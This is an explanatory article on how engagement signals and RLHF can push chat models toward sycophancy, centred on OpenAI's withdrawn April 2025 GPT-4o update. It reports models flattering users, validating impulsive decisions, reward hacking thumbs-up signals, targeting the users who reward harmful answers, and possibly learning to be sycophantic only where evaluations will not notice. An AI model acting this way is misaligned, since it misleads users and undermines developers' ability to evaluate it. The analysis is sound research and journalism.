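# Engagement optimisation in AI products and the feedback loop between flattering outputs and training data

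## How chat models are trained and what engagement measures

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The companies that run these products record which answers users rate well, which of two answers they choose, how long they talk and whether they return. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product to raise such measures. Sycophancy, or flattery, means telling users what they want to hear beyond what the facts or their own interests warrant. The worry is that if people reward flattery, and companies use those rewards to build the next model, that model may flatter more and be rewarded more for it.

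### From text prediction to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training, the name for all further training, turns the model into an assistant and gives it much of its manner. Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model without post-training supplies George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and scraps of web page. A post-trained model of the same size names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

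The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a range of requests. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Writing good answers is slow and judging them is easier, so the contractors next ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. Such rankings are called preference data.

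No team can read every answer that a model produces during training, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. It gives each answer a single score. In the reinforcement learning stage, the chat model wrote answers to further requests, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It used about 13,000 requests for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement stage, very little text by the standards of the field. It still had a large effect. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

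A reward model learns what the people who ranked the answers approve of. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. An answer can also win approval without being true because, as Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternatives on offer. When both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns from that choice.

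Post-training has expanded a good deal since 2022. In mathematics and programming, developers now also reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer, without relying on anyone's opinion. They also combine several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

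The weights can determine which answer gets the higher total score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a blunt answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for how well users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If correctness counts for 80 per cent of the total and liking for 20, the blunt answer wins by 0.88 to 0.68. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, even though the answers and their individual scores are the same.

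Real training doesn't follow the arithmetic exactly, because some scores are easier to raise than others. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, offers the intuition that reinforcement learning will always improve the objective that is easiest to move. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers depart from those of the model they started with, which limits how far any reward can change the model.

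### What counts as sycophancy

Everyday cases of sycophancy come in four forms. A model can agree with an error, as when a user asks for a travel plan to "Sydney, the capital of Australia" and the reply repeats the mistake. It can drop a right answer under pushback. For example, a user asks how many days February 2028 has, gets the right answer of 29, and objects that it must be 28, so the model apologises and changes its answer to 28. It can validate a bad decision, such as by applauding the courage of a user who plans to resign tomorrow, with no savings, after one argument with a manager. It can also give unearned praise, such as by telling a user that a weak poem belongs in print.

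The first two forms fit the definition that most researchers start from. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The last two forms need a broader definition because a resignation or a poem can't be checked against a correct answer, and researchers have broadened it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some studies count agreement with false claims, while others count endorsement of what the user did in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics, or failure to question how the user has framed a problem. A model could do badly on one of these measures and well on the rest, so a claim that one model is more sycophantic than another means little unless the reader knows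 which test was used.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They also point out that the word ordinarily implies a person who fawns to gain favour. Applied to a language model, it describes a pattern in the answers without implying a motive.

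Kind words are not always flattery. A user who is frightened before an operation may need comfort, and a model can give it without being inaccurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and keeping to what is true, and sorts cases by what the model aligns with, how it does so and how much harm follows. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who aim to make you happy in the short term regardless of what comes later. Most engagement measures also focus on the short term.

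### What engagement data records

Companies have good reason to want this data, because contractors working through a list of other people's questions represent the public poorly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that user feedback is free, arrives continuously, suits the company's commercial interests and promises answers better suited to each person. The feedback is also informative. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But every common measure records how users react to an answer, which can differ from whether it benefits them.

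The broadest measure of engagement is how many people return. A company counts the different people who open the product in a day (daily active users) or a week (weekly active users), and tracks how many of them come back. Each return counts the same, whatever the reason. One person might come back because yesterday's answer fixed a spreadsheet, another because it didn't, and a third because nobody else takes their side in a family argument. Someone who got a complete answer may have no reason to open the product again for a month.

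Session length, measured in minutes or messages, has a similar flaw. A user can spend two hours finishing a hard piece of work or going in circles. A model that gets the answer right in its first reply shortens the session, so the improvement appears as a drop in average session length.

Ratings seem to measure quality more directly than engagement does, since the user is at least judging the answer, but the user judges it on the spot. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why a thumbs-up can be misleading. People may like having their views confirmed, and they may rate advice before they see its consequences. They may also not see what the chatbot did. For example, a user who asks it to book a flight may be pleased to read that the booking succeeded when it didn't. Some users may also rate dishonestly to push the model towards bad behaviour.

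In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers and the user picks one. This removes some of the guesswork because both answers respond to the same message, but the choice shows only which one the user preferred, not whether either was good. The choice can also be noisy. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered him in which the answers barely differed in content. Presentation matters too, and he observes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. He also records an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a request should judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Users of a consumer product judge answers to their own requests, whereas contractors can judge answers to requests written by others.

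Companies can also read indirect signs, such as a user asking for the answer again, sending an angry message or closing the tab, though a closed tab is very ambiguous evidence.

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares what they do. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users before release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Random assignment lets the company be fairly confident that the new model caused any difference in behaviour. But the test still measures how much users like the model, not how much it helps them. To measure help, someone would have to check the answers against the facts, or ask users some weeks later how their decisions turned out. An average can also rise while a small group of users does worse.

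Lambert connects the general problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. During training, the reward can keep rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall.

### The loop in five links

The worry about flattery and engagement breaks down into five claims:

1. People reward flattery. They rate it higher, choose it over the alternative or come back for it.
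2. The product records that reward.
3. The company uses the record to select a model from several candidates, or to train one.
4. The resulting model flatters more than the one before it.
5. The next generation inherits the increase, and the process starts again from a higher level.

Each claim can hold or fail separately. People might enjoy flattering answers but tire of a product that gives them nothing else, so ratings could rise while return visits fall. A company might store millions of thumbs-ups and never train on them; Lambert notes that some applications use such choices only to compare models. Training on these ratings might not change the level of flattery if the signals for correctness carry enough weight. A large increase in one release might also disappear in the next because the developers noticed it, or because they started from a new base model with new preference data. The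 ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 lasted only days, so it offers little evidence about whether flattery carries over from one release to the next.

A model could plausibly inherit a habit such as flattery from an earlier model. OpenAI could repeat InstructGPT's ranking and reinforcement stages on the latest model, so that raters in each round ranked answers from the model trained in the previous one. OpenAI also says that the ideal answers it uses for SFT come from people or from existing models, so a new model could learn an existing model's habits without any user rating a response. Flattery can also arise without engagement data if paid raters like it, so a model's flattery is not by itself evidence that the feedback loop is operating.

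### The precedent of recommender systems

Systems that recommend news stories, videos or posts have learned from their users' clicks for much longer than chat models have. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. It can do the latter by driving away users who are hard to predict or by changing the tastes of those who stay. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for this kind of change, in which an algorithm's output alters the data it later receives.

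An ordinary learner rewarded only for the current click has no way to benefit from changing tomorrow's readers. The paper calls the incentive to change them present but hidden, and uses a simulated news site to test what would reveal it. A simulated reader arrives, the recommender picks the top story, and the reader clicks according to taste. Seeing a story on a topic always increases that type of reader's interest in the topic, and types of reader who like what they see visit more often. Some recommenders were trained in the ordinary way. Others were trained in a population of 20, where copies of the best fifth replaced the worst fifth after every ten steps.

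Selection within the population made the recommenders more accurate. It also made readers' interests shift faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment is not evidence of how real readers respond. Within the simulation, adding a round of selection to the training method increased the effect on users without any change to how the recommenders were scored. A remedy that moved learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the users it had changed, worked in simpler tests but failed on the simulated news site.

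The paper says that the same problem can arise wherever human feedback enters training, since one way to please people is to make them easier to please. A company that picks between chat models by comparing weeks of return visits is also running a form of selection, which can favour effects on users that ratings of single answers would miss. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's process is far slower and better supervised than a contest in which 20 programs are culled every ten steps. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, with staff trying out each new model before launch.

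## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Companies seldom explain how they choose new versions of their chat models, but OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the decision behind the update for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

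### How OpenAI chose the update

Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected and asked why usage mattered, since OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

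User preferences had also guided at least one earlier release. In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that, according to its experiments and user comments, ChatGPT users tended to prefer. It admitted in the same note that it couldn't yet explain how the new answers differed from the old ones.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding, and at vaguer things such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

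The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off, that it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. They leave it unclear whether the people who approved HH knew of a specific fault or only of a vague unease. In both accounts, OpenAI weighed good test results against its testers' subjective objections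 and launched because users had liked the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It told users that it had made "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he was conceding that the model "glazes too much", slang for overpraising.

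Examples spread over the weekend. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for comments on an outline and being told that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She says she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. More worryingly, OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

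By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new wording. According to his copies, which Goldman quotes, the company replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

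New instructions could have only a limited effect, because OpenAI had released a retrained model and not just a new prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is part of its weights and nobody can simply switch it off. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that free users got the old version before paying users.

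### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Critics found the account lacking in detail. OpenAI published a longer one on 2 May.

According to the longer account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

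Adding a score to a weighted total reduces each older score's share unless someone rebalances the rest. The thumbs signal could therefore have increased flattery in two ways. It rewarded some flattering answers directly, since user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable reply, and it diluted the signal that had penalised them. OpenAI is less sure about the effect of memory. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

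How OpenAI turned clicks into a reward has to be inferred. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This would be feasible but unusual, because reward models normally learn from comparisons between answers, and a click rates only one. He suspects that the resulting score was too easy to raise, so training kept increasing it after the answers had stopped improving. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down in frustration, but he finds it unsurprising that thumbs-up is associated with answers that work as engagement bait.

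It is unclear whether OpenAI had used these ratings in training before. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the industry closely, was surprised that the company apparently hadn't used them in this way, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, read the account the same way. But in its first post, OpenAI described incorporating signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down as part of how it ordinarily teaches its models. Perhaps the earlier use was less direct. The safest conclusion is that the April update added a separate reward based on these ratings.

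OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". Engineers could check it with an ablation, in which they train the model again with one change left out, measure how much it flatters, and repeat this for each of the other changes. OpenAI hasn't published an ablation, the weights of its reward signals, or any measurement of how much more HH flattered than the version before it, so an outsider can't tell whether the thumbs signal caused most of the increase or a small part.

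Employees gave the New York Times a firmer diagnosis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams working on ChatGPT met on the Monday to review what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This makes it more plausible that user feedback was the main cause, but it is weak confirmation, because the people describing the diagnosis come from the company that made it. The diagnosis is also simpler than the explanation OpenAI published at the end of that week. The engineers may have learned in the meantime that several changes were involved, or the company may have preferred to blame several changes rather than one.

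### Training on feedback and choosing by feedback

User feedback affected the outcome at two points. During training, the thumbs ratings served as a reward, which changed how the model answered. After training, OpenAI relied on the A/B test to pick HH and then to overrule the testers who disliked it.

The training reward and the launch decision were separate problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. If OpenAI had left out the thumbs reward but still let the A/B test decide, some candidates would probably have flattered more than others because they came from different training recipes. If users like flattery, the test would have tended to favour those candidates. If OpenAI had kept the thumbs reward but given the Model Behavior team a veto, it would still have trained a flattering model, but only the small number of people in the test would have used it.

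The two uses of feedback can also favour different habits. Choosing a model by how often users return can reward one that always finds a reason to continue the conversation, even if ratings of single answers would not reward it. The Model Behavior team complained that HH had this habit.

Even so, the A/B test doesn't show that flattery brought people back. It compared whole models, and HH differed from its predecessor in several ways. OpenAI also advertised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better judgement about when to save memories, and either could have brought people back. There are no public figures for HH's winning margin or the length of the test. No one outside OpenAI knows how much the losing candidates flattered users. If OpenAI had trained all of them with the thumbs reward, releasing the runner-up might have made little difference.

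### Why testing didn't catch the fault

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and HH did well on them. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users coming to rely on models emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

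The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and did not cover cases such as an ordinary person with a bad business plan. The company was also extending its tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, though it had used those more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in place, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022, and some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI had none. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had one. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), posted under the name sjadler, he also asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI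 had run them.

The A/B test failed for a different reason. It was meant to find the version that users liked best, and it apparently did. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in such a test, and the company mistakes the fault for an improvement. Adding more users wouldn't help, because the test would only measure the same preference more precisely. A longer test might help if people tire of praise. Goldman was pleased at first and later suspicious, and a test that ended early enough would have recorded only the pleasure.

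It is unclear why the public objected so strongly to a model that the test users had preferred. The two groups may have been different. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and people who post about chatbots on X are not a random sample. The average user may still have preferred HH on the day OpenAI withdrew it. People may also have changed their minds when they saw ChatGPT giving everyone else the same compliments. OpenAI says that by Sunday early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, made it clear that the model wasn't behaving as it should, but it has released no figures on ratings or return visits from those days.

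The testers who noticed a problem had little evidence to counter the favourable metrics. Lambert estimates that a release of this kind involves hundreds of separate signals, and nearly all of them looked good for HH. He points out that researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and that models seem odd often enough that stopping a launch over a feeling looks risky. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it improved its evaluations. That seems right, although OpenAI's check of having experienced people talk to the model did work, and OpenAI discounted their opinion.

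### The version that came back

OpenAI restored the version from 27 March, which staff called GG. It described GG to users as an earlier version "with more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had already criticised it. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which he complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Those updates were GG and then HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

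The rollback therefore removed the most recent increase in flattery but left the earlier one in place. OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs signal in the April update, so something else must have made GG sycophantic. The problem may have begun even before GG, which appeared at the end of March. That month, Altman and other executives received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Any emails that arrived before GG appeared were about an older version. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, an article on GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, reports that OpenAI trained updates to the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, so user feedback could have influenced these earlier versions by another route.

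After OpenAI restored GG, it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The conversations it describes span the spring and summer of 2025, far beyond the few days when HH was available. The cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened, but they are a reason not to treat the April episode as a fault that lasted one weekend.

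### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to do so based on indirect measurements or people's impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the objections to HH could have been enough to block it. Somebody would still have had to decide that they were serious enough, and the company did not say who, or give its testers a veto.

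OpenAI also promised to:

- add evaluations for sycophancy to its release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations

In its first post, OpenAI had said it would revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and let users choose among several default personalities.

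The company did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. A shift to long-term satisfaction may help, but that depends on how the company measures satisfaction, which it did not explain. HH had already won on return visits, so it would have done well if the company meant to measure satisfaction that way.

Lowe was glad that OpenAI had published the longer account, but he thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Adler's public comments were mostly about testing. He welcomed OpenAI's admission that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy, and hoped it would now have an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec.

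He doubted, though, that the company could simply train the flattery away. He told Goldman that a developer who tries to teach a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Such a model could pass a test made up of obviously bad ideas, such as a soggy cereal cafe, and still take the user's side in a family quarrel after hearing only the user's account.

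## Four views of what drives the flattery

People who build and study chat models disagree about what causes flattery, and a company that doesn't know the cause will struggle to train it out. Some blame the pressure to bring users back. OpenAI treats the April update as a mistake in how it weighted its training rewards. Several researchers trace most of the problem to parts of training in which users play no role. Some users reject the complaint because they want a warm and encouraging chatbot. More than one of these views could be right. A model might learn to flatter from the example answers it imitates, then flatter more because users click thumbs-up on flattering answers.

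### Incentives select for flattery

Gretchen Krueger worked on policy research at OpenAI (she is not the Krueger of the recommender paper). In 2020 one of the company's customers was Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some of its users had come to depend on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Krueger asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told them that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

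Krueger was talking about engagement in general. Applied to flattery, the argument has four premises:

1. A company keeps the changes that improve its ratings or bring people back more often.
2. At least some users reward answers that flatter them.
3. The company's measures record the reward but not the reason for it.
4. The harm that flattery does comes later, and mostly out of the company's sight.

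Flattering versions of a model will therefore tend to beat honest ones unless something else counts against them. This can happen even if nobody wants it. OpenAI's engineers could have favoured HH just by trusting their test results.

The second premise requires less than it seems to. The argument would still work if most users preferred honest answers, because a model can treat different people differently. Williams and colleagues, who trained models on simulated users, argue that a model can learn to recognise the few people who reward harmful answers and behave well with everyone else. The company's average scores might then look healthy. They also doubt that a better training method would help, because they think the root of the problem is feedback that a model can game, and a more powerful method would only get better at gaming it. They expect companies to train chat models much as they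 train recommender systems, because the commercial incentives are similar.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, focus on the delay between an answer and its effects. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the user from facing the obvious, and ratings of single answers don't capture that harm. They call this a credit-assignment problem, meaning that when a result arrives late, it is hard to tell which earlier answer caused it. Because training needs plentiful feedback, developers fall back on what they can collect immediately, which is whether the user liked the answer.

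Flattery may also bring people back to a chatbot partly by making them rely on it. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which links sycophantic models to greater dependence on the AI. If that dependence does lead people to return, the company would count their visits as a success.

The argument shows that incentives push companies towards flattery, but not how strongly. A company that gives enough weight to accuracy could overcome this pressure, as the example of the blunt and flattering answers showed. This also makes the argument hard to refute, because whenever flattery falls, its supporters can say that something else outweighed the pressure. But the argument does lead to one testable prediction. If incentives are the cause, flattery should gradually return after each fix, because the company still rewards it. Anderson and colleagues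 expect this where developers change only the product around a model, with new settings or reminders, and keep training the model itself for short-term approval.

### Return visits mostly measure usefulness

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* makes the opposing case. The company published it on 4 August 2025, about three months after withdrawing the April update. OpenAI says it cares more about people doing what they came to do and then getting back to their lives than about clicks or time spent. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. For instance, ChatGPT's agent feature can book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

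OpenAI tracks whether people return each day, week or month "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The reasoning is that people go back to tools that work. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, but they have less reason to return if it didn't help them understand their lab results.

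The second half of the case is about money. OpenAI says its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, extends this argument to the whole industry. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, an online summary of his remarks, he starts from the maxim "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome". On this argument, a company that profits from attention has a reason to say whatever keeps people talking, because it gains from every extra minute, while a company that sells subscriptions has no such reason. The standard ChatGPT subscription launched at $20 a month, and a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes of use as for ten hours, although the ten hours cost OpenAI more to provide.

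A pattern in ChatGPT's usage gives the argument some support. Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT*, which introduces an interview with Turley recorded the day before GPT-5 launched, describes a retention curve that "smiles", in which users leave, then come back months later and use the product more. This is how people would behave if they found little use for an early version and later heard that it had improved. People hooked on praise would be unlikely to go without it for months. But users may also have returned for other reasons, including a friendlier model.

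On this view, April was an error in an otherwise sound system. OpenAI says it has since changed how it uses feedback and is improving its long-term measures of usefulness. The August statement also announced several measures that make little sense for a company trying to hold people's attention:

- ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions.
- It would soon stop giving a verdict on questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and help the user think the decision through.
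- More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped OpenAI write standards for judging complex conversations.
- An advisory group would bring in experts on mental health, youth development and how people interact with computers.

OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. These measures are evidence of intent, though some, such as the break reminder with its "Keep chatting" button, require little sacrifice from the company.

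Turley and his critics agree that incentives shape products but disagree mainly about which incentive OpenAI has. His argument is strong on time spent but weaker on return visits, which OpenAI does track, and on renewals, which any subscription business depends on. A subscriber who would miss the praise has a reason to renew. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, the protests were strong enough that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers. Some people were evidently willing to pay for a model that Futurism calls "uniquely sycophantic".

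The subscription premise has also weakened since Turley made the argument. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Star's *A former OpenAI researcher just issued a warning about ChatGPT ads* (2026). Zoe Hitzig, who had spent two years at the company as a researcher, warned that the new direction could put users at serious risk. A business that sells advertising usually earns more when people use the product more. OpenAI can therefore no longer say that it has nothing to gain from longer conversations, though this doesn't prove that it now trains its models to encourage them.

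Even the account of April as a weighting error can be read in more than one way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the effect of the thumbs signal as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted. Lowering the signal's weight solves the problem if OpenAI simply set it too high, but if the signal measures whether an answer pleases when it should measure whether it helps, a lower weight reduces the flattery without removing its cause.

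### The cause lies in other parts of training

Both arguments assume that users' reactions are an important source of flattery. Several research groups challenged that assumption in 2026. Most companies release only a finished model or nothing. A few developers also publish the versions saved after each stage of training, along with much of the data, so researchers can test each version to see when a behaviour appears.

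In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three families of open models. They argue that sycophancy mostly develops before preference training, during the initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also supplies many more examples than preference training does. If they are right, a developer could train a model without any thumbs-up data and it would still flatter users.

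They also object to blaming users with the usual explanation that models flatter because people like flattery, since developers choose the training data and tend to benefit from the extra engagement. They criticise the companies for their choice of data and recommend selecting it more carefully from the start.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think sycophancy has no single cause because the term covers two behaviours. A model may lean towards a claim in the user's question, such as "I think the answer is B", or it may answer correctly and then give way when the user objects. They trace the first behaviour to the initial training on text and the second to post-training. They think earlier researchers disagreed about the origin of sycophancy partly because those researchers had measured different things.

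Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, disagree with Yang and colleagues about which stage of training is responsible. They find that preference training can make a model much more likely to abandon a right answer, even when the answers it learns from contain no visible flattery. But the preferences they studied came from AI models rather than users. Models wrote the answers, and the preferred answer in each pair was either the larger model's or the one that another model picked. In their account, the trained model picks up the tendencies of the model that wrote the preferred answers.

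The three groups trace sycophancy to different origins, but none of their accounts depends on users enjoying flattery. So a law or company policy that banned training on engagement data would probably leave a good deal of sycophancy in place.

Even if fine-tuning makes a model somewhat sycophantic, it can become far more so when a company rewards it for thumbs-ups. The complaint in April 2025 was about this kind of increase, in a model that had already been through every earlier stage of training. Users' preferences may also affect the example answers indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies' models generated a sizeable share of the fine-tuning data they examined. Those models had already been through preference training, with methods that outsiders can't inspect. If a company had trained one of them to please its users, other developers could copy that behaviour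 by fine-tuning on its answers, without collecting any ratings themselves.

### Adults may choose a warm chatbot

The first three views treat flattery as a fault and disagree about what causes it. The fourth is that much of what critics call flattery is warmth, which adults are entitled to choose. OpenAI's staff were already divided over this in 2020, when Krueger and others argued that letting Replika use the company's technology was risky, and some colleagues replied that adults should be allowed to do as they liked.

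The objection gained force in August 2025, when many users lost access to GPT-4o. They told OpenAI that the replacement was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model but did not always let users stay on it. In a statement of 28 September, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained that OpenAI was testing a system that could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through. OpenAI described this as extra care, but to users who had deliberately picked GPT-4o, it could look like the company was overriding their choice because of what they wanted to talk about.

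Sam Altman made a related argument on 14 October, saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* quotes him as saying this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He announced that verified adults could have erotic conversations with it from December. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he considered the serious mental health problems mitigated, and that users could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

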